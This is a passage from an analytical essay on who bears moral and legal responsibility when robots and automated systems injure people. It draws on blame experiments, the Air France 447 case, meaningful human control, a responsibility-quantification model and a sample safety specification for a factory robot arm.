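The fourth premise is correct that nobody can approve each command in a fast control loop. But as the Tempe crash showed, other people largely decide in advance how much time is available. A company can limit a learning machine's speed or switch off its learning after testing, options the fifth premise omits by presenting only a choice between using such machines and doing without them.

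Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion may not follow. Porter imagines a care home where a robot helps a resident, Tom, to stand up. The robot adapts its pressure and speed to each user, and its developers worked with physical therapists and specialists in ageing to make it safe. One day Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

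Porter grants that nobody had enough control or knowledge at that moment, but traces responsibility to the people who delegated the task, including whoever put the robot to work in the home and those who designed and approved it for that purpose. The injury is attributable to them, so they have to answer for it. They also deserve blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the robot did not justify the risk to residents.

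When everyone was careful and the purpose was good, nobody deserves blame, as someone who believes in the responsibility gap could point out. But a harm without blame is not always a gap. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a Mars rover in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is responsible, and society shares the cost. Tom's case is more troubling because others chose the risk that injured him. He is owed an explanation and probably money, and Porter's account identifies who should provide them even if nobody did wrong.

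Köhler reaches a similar result with a different argument. The philosopher Sven Nyholm describes robots as supervised agents, which pursue goals within certain rules while someone with authority can stop them. Nyholm concludes that people should share responsibility for a robot's actions as they do when acting together. Köhler replies that supervising a robot differs from acting together with it, and that using a robot is more like using an animal as an instrument. A farmer who sends a dog to round up sheep is responsible for the chase, even though the dog picks its own route.

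In the panel case, the instrument's user is less obvious. The worker handles the arm, but the factory bought it and assigned him to it. Treating him as the user could turn him into a moral crumple zone, so Köhler's answer works only once we know whose purposes the arm served and who could have set it up differently.

### Whether physical coupling strengthens the argument

Physical coupling makes a robot harder to predict even if the robot does not learn. In the two-spring model, the position of the handle depends on the person's stiffness and target, which the manufacturer cannot know. This unpredictability supports Matthias's control premise, but it has a cause that he did not consider.

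However, engineers can limit a coupled robot's behavior without predicting it. If its motor can supply at most 20 newtons, the robot cannot sustain a pull of more than 20 newtons, however the user grips the handle. Colgate and Schenkel's condition similarly covers every passive hand. A manufacturer that omits such a limit cannot excuse itself by saying that the user's movements were unforeseeable.

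The control premise is stronger when a limit that would prevent injury would also stop the robot from doing its job. Tom's robot may have to supply several hundred newtons to help him stand, which is enough to injure a shoulder if it pulls at the wrong angle. Safety then depends on the robot recognising how Tom is moving, and nobody could fully predict how well it would do that. But the designers still controlled whether to use a sling that spreads the load, and the care home controlled whether a member of staff stood beside him.

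Coupling and learning together create a further problem, because the people who physically handle the robot also train it. An arm might adjust how hard it pushes to suit the worker holding the other end of a panel. After a month with a strong man on the day shift, it might push harder and injure a smaller colleague on her first night. Matthias describes such changes as a transfer of control from the programmer to the robot's surroundings. Here the surroundings include the man on the day shift, but he gained no useful control because he did not know he was training the arm. The integrator could have made the arm reset at each change of shift.

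### The case for making a robot a legal party

A legislature could make robots liable even if they cannot deserve blame. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for doing so. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies assign when it is useful, and think lawmakers can assign the parts separately. An AI system could hold money and face lawsuits without having a vote, and no one would have to believe that it is conscious.

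Leibo and colleagues use the ship as their main precedent. Shipowners may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. A court can seize the ship and, if the owner does not appear and pay, sell it to compensate the claimant. They want a similar remedy for AI agents whose owners nobody can find, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. A rule that every agent must have a responsible owner would not help the people such an agent harms, but a court could seize the agent's funds or suspend its software.

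Placing responsibility on the agent itself works only if the agent has funds. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", under which an AI agent would have to hold registered capital or insurance before it could operate. The name comes from the money that Roman slave owners set aside for slaves to trade with, which capped the owners' liability. Leibo and colleagues also cite an argument that AI systems with property could be deterred because they would have something to lose.

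The case for holding the machine itself responsible is weaker for robots than for software, because ownerless robots are much rarer. A robot arm needs floor space, electricity and repairs, so an investigator can usually find whoever provides them.

When there is an owner, giving the robot a legal status could leave victims worse off. Suppose the arm that broke the woman's wrist has a fund of €50,000, her losses come to €200,000, and the law caps the owner's liability at the fund. She cannot recover the other €150,000. The cap also makes the next injury more likely. If a €20,000 sensor would prevent a 20% chance of such an injury, it saves an expected €40,000 and is worth buying. But it saves an owner who can lose only €50,000 an expected €10,000, so that owner has a financial reason not to buy it.

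Political interest in AI personhood goes back to a European Parliament recommendation to explore a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes critics' worry that an AI "person" would shield its developers and own nothing beyond what they gave it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that injured people could end up suing defendants without assets, but adds that compulsory insurance could prevent this.

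With full insurance the woman would receive her €200,000, but the factory or the manufacturer would pay the premiums. The law could require them to insure the arm without making it a legal person. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that people can already create companies for AI systems, subject to the usual rules on limited liability, and that abandoned slavery laws are a poor foundation for new laws.

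Punishing an AI system is difficult as well. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), someone whose agent has lost its ID can create another with a new ID to commit the same crime. Leibo and colleagues propose recording which agents descend from which, so that a replacement inherits restrictions. A robot's body is harder to copy, and a court could impound it. But if 10,000 arms run the same program, impounding one leaves 9,999 with the same fault. Ordering the manufacturer to correct the program would fix all of them.

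Legal status is most useful for software whose owner no longer exists or has lost control of it. Giving a factory arm legal status would add a defendant that could pay damages only with money someone else had provided.

### Whom people blame when a robot fails

Jurors, managers and injured people may blame robots whatever philosophers conclude. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 students each spend about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. At the end of the session, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), each student had two minutes to find at least seven objects in a room to win $20. All of them succeeded, but Robovie said they had found only five. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating.

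In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students said that Robovie was at least partly to blame for the false score. They held it less accountable than they would a person, but more accountable than a vending machine. A researcher hidden in another room was controlling the robot, and the false score had been planned. The students blamed the robot because they could see no sign that people were responsible.

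People also blame a robot more when it is described as autonomous. Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan gave 164 people descriptions of workplace tasks that had gone wrong, according to Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved*. The participants divided the blame among the human, the robot and the surroundings. The study's abstract, which Inverse reproduced, reports that a non-autonomous robot received almost as little blame as the surroundings, and an autonomous one almost as much as the human. An NC State press release made the stronger claim that participants usually blamed the robot when it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it.

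Calling a machine "autonomous" may be enough to make people blame it more for an accident. In *Hazardous machinery*, people blamed machines more for accidents when the researchers called them "autonomous robots" rather than "machines". A manufacturer's marketing could therefore influence whom people blame.

People can blame a robot more without blaming the humans involved any less. Kneer, who studied whether people attribute guilty states of mind to robots, worries that blame will shift away from owners, users and designers. But in *Hazardous machinery*, the people responsible for safe operation received similar blame whether the accident involved a "robot" or a "machine".

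Sometimes people blame the machine too little. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, described cars that had killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. When only the second driver made a mistake by swerving into the pedestrian, people blamed a human and a machine about equally. When both drivers failed to avoid the pedestrian, people blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second.

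The machine received less blame when it had a human partner, even if it had made the same mistake.

| Who was driving when the car failed to avoid the pedestrian | Average blame for the machine |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 75.6 |
| Machine, with a human ready to override it | 59.5 |
| Human, with a machine ready to override | 48.5 |

Awad and colleagues combined the ratings for the car with those for the company that made it, so a human partner seems to reduce the blame placed on the manufacturer too. The effect did not appear in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. A belief that machines are less competent could not explain the effect, since participants rated humans and machines as equally competent.

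The Tempe crash resembles the cases in which both drivers fail, and prosecutors charged only the operator. The experiment suggests that a jury might find it easy to overlook the engineers, but it does not show that the prosecutors were biased, because the operator's conduct gave them independent reasons to charge her.

Another driving study, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blame machines more than humans for the same mistakes. Each of its 198 participants read six stories about a crash caused by a driver's mistake. Those who read about machine drivers assigned more blame than those who read about human drivers, in both simple and complex situations. The two studies' results do not directly conflict on shared mistakes, because each story in this one had a single driver. But their results differ when only one driver errs, and the difference in their scenarios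 does not clearly explain why. Lawyers therefore cannot assume that a jury will be too harsh or too lenient toward the machine.

In both studies, participants also gave very similar ratings for blame and causation. Many people apparently go from "the car caused it" to "the car is to blame" without noticing that they have made an inference.

In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) did find a difference between the two. They had 48 people play a money game against a human, a small robot and a computer. In each of ten rounds, both players chose whether to ask for more money or give it to the other. The researchers told participants that the average winnings were 500 yen, but the opponent always asked for more in six of the ten rounds, so someone who asked for more every time would win only 340 yen. Participants then rated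 how far they and their opponent had each caused the disappointing result, and how far each was responsible for it.

On average, the type of opponent made no significant difference. But participants who thought the robot was more capable of planning and acting saw it less as the cause, and those who thought it was more capable of feeling held it more responsible. Cheng and Zhang cite this experiment as evidence that people blame robots because they credit them with human-like minds, but only the result about feeling supports that. Both results are correlations in a small group. The questionnaire also covered only the two players, so participants could not use it to assign responsibility to the researchers, who had fixed the opponent's choices and invented the 500-yen average.

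A robot's apparent social identity may affect blame too. In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) describe a study in which men preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices to those with male voices, and interrupted assistants more often than women did. They argue that faulty robots with female traits could reinforce expectations that women should apologise and repair mistakes, and that people might then blame women who do not. Their argument is theoretical, and no experiment has yet tested whether blame carries over from a faulty robot to a human colleague.

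### Why a body matters

People see minds in very simple moving things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic animation by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel of moving triangles and a circle, in which viewers described pursuit, conflict and fear. One explanation is that people tend to detect agents too readily because, for our ancestors, mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator was safer than missing a real one.

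A robot encourages this tendency more than a loan-scoring program does. Cheng and Zhang point out that people make way for robots, mimic them and project emotions onto them, partly because robots occupy the same space. Leibo and colleagues mention American soldiers who named the robots in their units, gave them battlefield promotions and risked their lives to protect them, even though they knew the robots could not suffer.

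It is less clear which features of a body matter most. Gary (2014), in *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, showed 240 adults a video of Robovie working with a person. The accompanying descriptions varied whether the robot generated its own speech, movement and gaze or a person controlled them remotely. Adults attributed more agency to Robovie when it was described as generating its own speech, but movement and gaze did not have the same effect. Gary measured credit for good ideas rather than blame, and participants watched the robot on video rather than physically interacting with it.

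None of these experiments varied touch, which matters most for the panel. When the worker steps left and the arm pushes back, he may feel that the arm wants to go straight on. The push feels much like a colleague refusing to give way, although it comes from a control gain that an engineer chose. A worker with that impression could sincerely tell an investigator that the arm fought him.

Language can reinforce the impression that a robot acts intentionally. Freire and colleagues note that a verb such as "says" can lead readers to treat its subject as an intentional speaker. "Decided" can have the same effect when an accident report uses it to describe a robot.

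### When "the robot decided" hides a threshold

Suppose the arm has a camera, and its software estimates the probability that someone is within reach of the panel. The woman walks past, half hidden by the trolley, and the software's estimate is 0.3. The arm keeps moving, and the panel breaks her wrist. The factory's report says that the robot decided the path was clear.

But the software had estimated a 30% chance that someone was there. The arm kept moving because it was set to stop only above 50%. It would have stopped in time at the old threshold of 5%, but the factory manager had raised the threshold a month earlier because the arm was stopping needlessly 40 times a day.

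Any such threshold implies a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. If p is the probability that someone is there, H the harm of hitting a person and S the cost of a needless stop, it makes sense to stop when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × S, which means when

p > S / (S + H)

With a threshold of 0.05, hitting someone counts as 19 times as bad as a needless stop, while with a threshold of 0.5 the two count as equally bad. The manager would surely have rejected the equal weighting if asked, but he saw only a setting that reduced the number of stops.

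This case is hard because part of Matthias's argument applies to it. The software learned to recognise people from examples, and perhaps nobody could have predicted that a trolley would reduce its estimate to 0.3. But the manager only needed to know that the estimates are sometimes low when a person is there, which is the reason for having a low threshold. Uber made a real choice of this kind when it delayed braking by one second to avoid false alarms.

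The person who set a threshold did not necessarily do wrong. Matthias describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer whose designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. He thinks the programmer is not to blame for a false alarm, provided that users know the program's limits. He may be right, but if so, it is because the programmer made a defensible choice, which a patient can ask to have explained. An engineer who had tested the arm and set the threshold at 0.05 could offer a similar defence.

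If the software learns the threshold itself, an engineer still has to choose how heavily to penalize each mistake during training. A penalty of 19 points for a collision and 1 for a needless stop again gives a threshold of 0.05.

If the software had given a probability of 0.01, the arm would have carried on at either setting, so raising the threshold would not have caused the injury. The investigator would then have to find out who approved the camera for a workshop full of trolleys, and whether anyone had tested it on people half hidden behind a trolley.

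## Leaving the human and organisational conditions unstated

Suppose the investigator also finds a rule in the factory's safety file: "A trained worker supervises the arm at all times." The rule leaves out what the worker can see from his end of the panel, whether he may stop a carry without asking, and how many seconds he has to do so. A factory could adopt this rule whether or not it had warning lights and a stop button within the worker's reach.

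The second error Küçükuncular warns about is leaving the human and organisational conditions unstated. The rule makes the worker responsible for preventing injuries. When one happens, an investigator can conclude that the worker failed without checking whether anyone could have prevented it.

### The moral crumple zone and Air France 447

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the worker can then be blamed for the failure of technology they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology because the blame falls on the operator. This can happen without anyone intending it, since the operator is the person nearest to the accident and early press reports tend to concentrate on what that person did.

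One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they believed too much was flowing. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging but had decided not to shut down the reactor. Within two weeks of the accident, a newspaper blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

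Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the crash of Air France Flight 447 as the clearest example of a moral crumple zone. An airliner on autopilot is an embodied robot, since it senses the air and moves its own control surfaces. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris entered a storm over the Atlantic, and ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the external sensors that measure airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system responded as designed by rejecting the unreliable data, switching off the autopilot and automatic thrust, and changing to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres.

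The two copilots, suddenly flying by hand, put the aircraft into a climb. It slowed until the wings no longer produced enough lift, a condition called a stall. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but they raised it. The *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigators, says that one of the steps leading to the accident was the crew's failure to connect the missing airspeed readings with the procedure for dealing with them. The aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. All 228 people on board died.

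Blaming only the pilots would leave out their training. The aircraft could still fly and an alarm was warning of the problem, but AVweb reports that neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or with unreliable airspeed readings. The Los Angeles Times' *French probe of 2009 crash in Atlantic blames pilots poor training* (2012) reports that investigators found no convincing evidence that the airline had developed and maintained the skills a crew needs when automation fails. Their director, Jean-Paul Troadec, said the same thing could have happened with a different crew, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash*. If he was right, replacing the pilots with others who had the same training would not have made the flight safe.

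The pilots therefore had physical control of the aircraft, but it is doubtful that they met the knowledge condition for blame. The Tempe safety driver, by contrast, knew what she was supposed to watch but was looking at her phone.

In 2023 a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved the mistakes caused it. On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeals court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted.

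Lawyers for the families argued that Airbus and Air France both knew about the problem with the tubes. An Associated Press investigation found that Airbus had known since at least 2002, according to WTOP News' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026). Prosecutors also cited poor training and a failure to follow up on earlier incidents, as CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* reports. Both companies deny criminal liability and said they would appeal, so the verdict may not be final.

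"Solely" is wrong if it refers to causes, because the crash would not have happened without the climb. It can be right about criminal fault if the companies were the only parties whose conduct was both blameworthy and a cause. The case also shows that a moral crumple zone need not be permanent, although the change took 17 years and the two pilots had died, so they could not give their own account.

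### Four tests of a fair role

The factory could have noticed the weakness of its rule before anyone was hurt by checking it against the four criteria Porter and colleagues propose for judging whether a role is appropriate. The role should be stated clearly, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable role is that of a driver who must instantly take over from an automated vehicle.

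A company might have one operator "supervise" eight delivery robots from a control room, using their cameras. "Supervise" could mean watching all eight continuously or helping a robot when it requests help. If a robot that has not requested help hits someone, the company may accuse the operator of failing to watch it, when he reasonably thought he only had to respond to requests.

The operator's role suits its context if he puts his effort where the risk is greatest. One robot may be outside a school at closing time while another crosses an empty yard, so requiring him to give every screen equal attention would be a poor rule.

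To see whether the role is achievable, suppose he looks at each of the eight screens for 3 seconds in turn, so a full cycle takes 24 seconds. A child steps in front of one robot, and he has 2 seconds to notice. He will notice in time only if he is already looking at that screen or reaches it within 2 seconds, so his chance is (3 + 2)/24, or about 21%. Even with two robots, he would miss one such event in six. These figures assume he never tires, but people cannot keep watching for rare events for long.

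The operator's duties also conflict. If each robot asks for help three times an hour and each request takes 90 seconds, the other seven take up 31.5 minutes of his time every hour. He will therefore be busy slightly more than half the time when a robot suddenly needs him. If the company also pays him a bonus for completed deliveries, every stop costs him money.

A better role for the operator would leave anything urgent to the robots' own sensors. He would answer requests within, say, two minutes, while the robot waited somewhere safe. The company could check from its records how often he met that limit, and give him fewer robots if he often missed it.

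A role can pass all four tests and still achieve very little. An operator whose only duty is to press "confirm" once an hour has a clear and achievable job, but the robots would behave the same way without him.

### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control is meant to exclude such empty roles. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and it soon became central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into two conditions that can apply to any automated system. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for what they do when they act through a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

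The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain that a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently if the reason were different. The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it.

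The arm in the panel case fails the first condition because it pushes back with the same force whether the worker pulled the panel by accident or to avoid a trolley. It could still meet the second condition if the integrator's engineer knew exactly how the arm would respond, tested it, and accepted responsibility for the setting in writing.

A delivery robot might do the reverse, passing tracking, at least in ordinary conditions, and failing tracing. It slows down near children and gives way to wheelchairs, as its owner and the people on the pavement would want. But the firm that trained it has closed, and nobody at the shop that runs it knows when its detection fails. If it hits someone, the shop may have to pay, but nobody can explain what went wrong or judge whether the robot should go out again.

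A system can also track immediate reasons but fail to track more distant ones. Baum and colleagues describe an example by the philosopher Giulio Mecacci, in which a self-driving car brakes, merges and gives way correctly but does not follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a robot arm could stop for every hand in its way but work too fast for the worker to check the far corner.

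Neither condition requires a person to approve each movement, so the idea is useful for robots whose control loops run faster than anyone can think. Baum and colleagues argue that people who oversee AI agents should do more of their work beforehand, by setting rules, limits and conditions for calling in a human. After each task, they should inspect the records and revise the rules. They should also keep the power to intervene. Baum and colleagues' main example is a software secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. Having a person approve each message would defeat the purpose of using it.

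They also distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, each of which points to different people. In the workshop, perhaps nobody wrote a rule about passers-by. Perhaps there was a rule, but an engineer translated it into the wrong threshold, or the arm did not stay within the threshold. Or perhaps the arm had been violating the rule for weeks and nobody had read the log.

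Critics object that "meaningful human control" has too many meanings to settle anything. Liu and Xu report that it has no universally accepted definition, that governments agree on the ideal but not on what it requires in practice, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. Even the two conditions do not specify whose reasons count. If the worker wants the arm to yield, the manager wants it to stay on its path, and the passer-by wants it to stop, then somebody can say that it tracked the relevant reasons whichever it does.

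Tracking is also hard to measure because it depends on what the robot would do in situations that mostly have not happened. Tests can cover only some of these situations, so they cannot fully establish tracking.

This objection is decisive if the deployer only promises meaningful human control in its safety file. It is weaker if the deployer lists the reasons the robot must respond to, ranks them and tests a sample of them, because other people can then check the list and disagree with it.

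### Measuring the human's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number that could show whether a person's role is empty. They assume that control is meaningful only if the person has some causal responsibility for the outcome. Their measure is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows what the automation did:

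Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, such as whether a carry goes ahead. H is entropy, which measures how hard something is to predict. It equals −Σ p × log₂(p), where p is the probability of each possibility. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty.

Suppose a robot arm recommends "go" before half of its carries and "wait" before the other half, and a supervisor makes the final decision. He departs from the advice 5% of the time, equally often in each direction. Without knowing the advice, an observer can only guess at his decision, so H(Z) is 1. With the advice, the observer will be right 95% of the time, and the remaining entropy is

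−0.05 × log₂(0.05) − 0.95 × log₂(0.95) ≈ 0.29

The supervisor's score is therefore about 0.29. The table shows the scores for other rates.

| How often the supervisor departs from the advice | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

At first, the score is much higher than the rate of departures, because even a few departures make his decisions noticeably harder to predict. The score is not the percentage of decisions he made himself.

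Halpern and Chockler's formula, 1/(N + 1), measures responsibility for one event after it happens. Douer and Meyer want an average over future events, so that a designer can compare systems before building them. When they applied their model to autonomous weapons, they found that the human's share of responsibility was often low even when the human performed major functions.

A person may have a duty without the authority to carry it out, or may depend on the machine for all information about the situation. The machine may also be so much more accurate that a sensible person nearly always agrees with it.

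Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model with real behaviour in two laboratory experiments. Participants sorted items into two categories with help from classification systems of differing ability. For each condition, Douer and Meyer calculated a theoretical score for someone who used the advice perfectly, then compared it with a measured score based on participants' choices and with their own ratings of how much they had contributed.

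The theoretical scores correlated strongly with both the measured scores and the ratings, except among people who were poor at the task and had a much better system to help them. These people followed the system's advice less than they should have, which made their measured share larger than the ideal one, so a larger human share can mean worse decisions.

Participants judged their own contributions fairly well, perhaps because they could see the system's advice separately from their own choice. A worker who holds one end of a panel while a robot holds the other cannot see the robot's input separately from his own, and his feeling of control is less reliable.

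The measure has serious limits as a test of oversight. A supervisor who ignored the advice and decided by coin toss would score 1, because nobody could predict the decisions from the advice. A supervisor who always did the opposite of what was advised would score 0, despite changing every outcome.

Agreeing with a recommendation adds nothing to the score, however carefully the supervisor checked it. If two supervisors each approve 200 recommendations in a row, both score 0, even if one inspects the bench every time and the other approves without looking. They differ in what they would have done if the arm had been wrong, and the factory could find that out by slipping in a few recommendations that it knows to be faulty.

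Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model also leaves out time. If Z is the decision the supervisor enters, an order to stop counts as much when it arrives after the arm has moved as when it arrives before. The model also assumes that the person and the machine behave consistently and that their characteristics are known, but a worker's habits can change within a month.

A score near zero is therefore a good reason to check whether the supervisor could ever change anything, but a high score is poor evidence that he controls the arm well.

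### How the loop affects blame

Engineers often classify oversight by the person's position relative to a decision loop. A human in the loop has to authorise each decision, while a human on the loop intervenes only when necessary. With a human out of the loop, the system runs by itself once deployed. The first two differ greatly for a fast robot, because a person in the loop can prevent a harmful movement by withholding approval, whereas a person on the loop has to notice the movement and stop it in time.

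Ordinary people may not see much difference. *In the loop, out of sync*, presented in 2026, reported two online experiments with 780 participants. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system wrongly gave a patient low priority and the patient died. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

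The first experiment had 260 participants and varied only whether the nurse was in, on or out of the loop. Ratings of the AI system were effectively the same in all three arrangements. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board were very similar whether the nurse was in the loop or on it. Taking the nurse out of the loop changed the ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board, and the nurse's changed most, by more than 1.39 standard deviations.

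The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When the system did not meet them, people held the IT staff and the board more responsible. The researchers call this effect pronounced, but by their figures it explains only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. Whether the system met the conditions made no detectable difference to the nurse's rating.

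This pattern would help create a moral crumple zone. Participants noticed that the system was badly designed and blamed its designers somewhat more, but they did not blame the nurse any less. A factory that moved its worker from approving each carry to watching for trouble might greatly reduce his control without reducing the blame he could expect. However, the scenarios involved medical decisions, with no robot and no deadline of a second or two. Participants might have been more forgiving if they had been asked to imagine letting go of a panel and reaching for a button.

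### What the organisation has to supply

Whether an operator can fairly be blamed depends heavily on the employer. Devitt (2022), writing about soldiers who work with AI, argues that people are blameworthy only if they know the situation, can intervene and are free to decide. Military organisations tend to blame civilian deaths on a few "bad apples", but Devitt thinks they can also "cook" good people by putting them in situations where they cannot make a sound decision.

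In a factory, training and displays give workers the knowledge they need, and staffing affects whether they can intervene. Their freedom to decide depends on incentives and on who has authority over safety. A worker may know that the panel is swinging and have a stop button within reach, but hesitate because he was reprimanded the last time he used it.

Past disasters suggest that organisations often know about a danger and fail to act. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) review accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and argue that people inside the organisations had recognised the hazards beforehand. Commercial pressure, constant rushing and a reluctance to hear bad news kept the organisations from acting on the warnings.

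One of their examples is Boeing's 737 MAX 8 airliner. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many safety activities for a new flight-control subsystem. It told regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and authorities grounded the fleet for well over a year. Like the crew of Flight 447, the pilots had to deal with automation that nobody had prepared them for.

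Kroll and colleagues recommend giving safety staff senior positions, rewarding people who persistently look for problems, and reviewing near misses as well as accidents. They also warn that risk management can become a ritual performed for its own sake. The rule that a worker must supervise "at all times" is easy to adopt as such a ritual because it requires no spending and no change in how the organisation works.

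A lawsuit against the humanoid robot maker Figure AI concerns what happens when a safety role lacks authority. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says the company dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

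Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes the complaint in detail. Gruendel alleges that when he arrived, Figure had no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. He says the chief executive and chief engineer approved his safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. According to the complaint, a robot in impact tests in July 2025 struck with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Gruendel also describes a malfunctioning robot that narrowly missed an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

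According to the complaint, nobody was tracking near misses like that one. Gruendel tried to have an emergency stop button added for employees who worked near the robots, and the company cooperated at first but then largely abandoned the effort. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that he also claims executives "gutted" a safety plan after presenting it to investors. Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial.

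Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims are falsehoods it will discredit in court. By early December 2026 the press had reported no ruling, settlement or trial date, so his claims remain allegations. A verdict may not settle whether the robots were dangerous, because the central question in the case is why the company dismissed him.

If the allegations are true, Gruendel's role failed two of Porter and colleagues' criteria. The role was not achievable, because he could recommend a stop button but not require one, and it conflicted with his interest in keeping his job. Douer and Meyer's description of a duty without the authority to carry it out would apply to him as well as to a machine operator. If the allegations are false, written requirements and incident records would still help a company in Figure's position show what it had done about each warning.

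### A specification for the panel bench

The factory could replace its one-sentence rule with a specification like the invented example below, which covers the bench where the worker and the arm carry panels.

It starts with physical limits, so that less depends on people. The arm moves no faster than 0.5 metres per second and pushes sideways with no more than 20 newtons, so a worker who pulls steadily with more force can move the panel his way. This lets the arm respond to his reason for stepping left. A gate closes the walkway during each carry. The worker holds the panel by a clip-on handle with a stop button under his thumb, and a loud tone sounds if the gate opens or the arm is more than 5 centimetres off its path.

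| Who may stop the arm | How | On what information | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety controller | Halts the arm and keeps hold of the panel | The gate has opened | 0.2 seconds |
| Worker at the panel | Presses the thumb button, at any time and without giving a reason | The tone, and what he sees and feels | 1.5 seconds after the tone |
| Anyone nearby | Presses a red button on the gatepost | What they happen to see | None, since they have no duty to watch |
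| Shift supervisor | Refuses to restart the arm after a stop | The record of the stop and an inspection of the bench | Before the next carry |
| Factory safety engineer | Withdraws the arm from use, without needing the plant manager's consent | Stop records, near-miss reports and test results | One working day after a report |

The worker's limit of 1.5 seconds is based on the time available. As before, half speed gives him 2 seconds when the corner is 1 metre from someone. The arm takes 0.05 seconds to stop and the tone may take 0.2 seconds to sound, which leaves him 1.75 seconds. With the button under his thumb, he needs about 0.9 seconds instead of 1.3. The limit therefore allows for slower days and leaves a quarter of a second to spare.

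Stopping the arm does not stop a worker who is still pulling, so the gate needs to be some distance away. If it is 2.5 metres from the farthest point the panel can reach, someone walking through at 1.6 metres per second takes almost 1.6 seconds to reach that point. The arm will have stopped well before then, and the worker has been trained to hold still when he hears the tone.

The factory has to check that he can meet the limit. In his first weeks, he does practice carries with nobody else nearby, and the safety engineer sounds the tone 60 times without warning. If he responds in time on all 60 occasions, his true rate of late responses is probably below 5%. Ten more tests each month show whether his attention has slipped.

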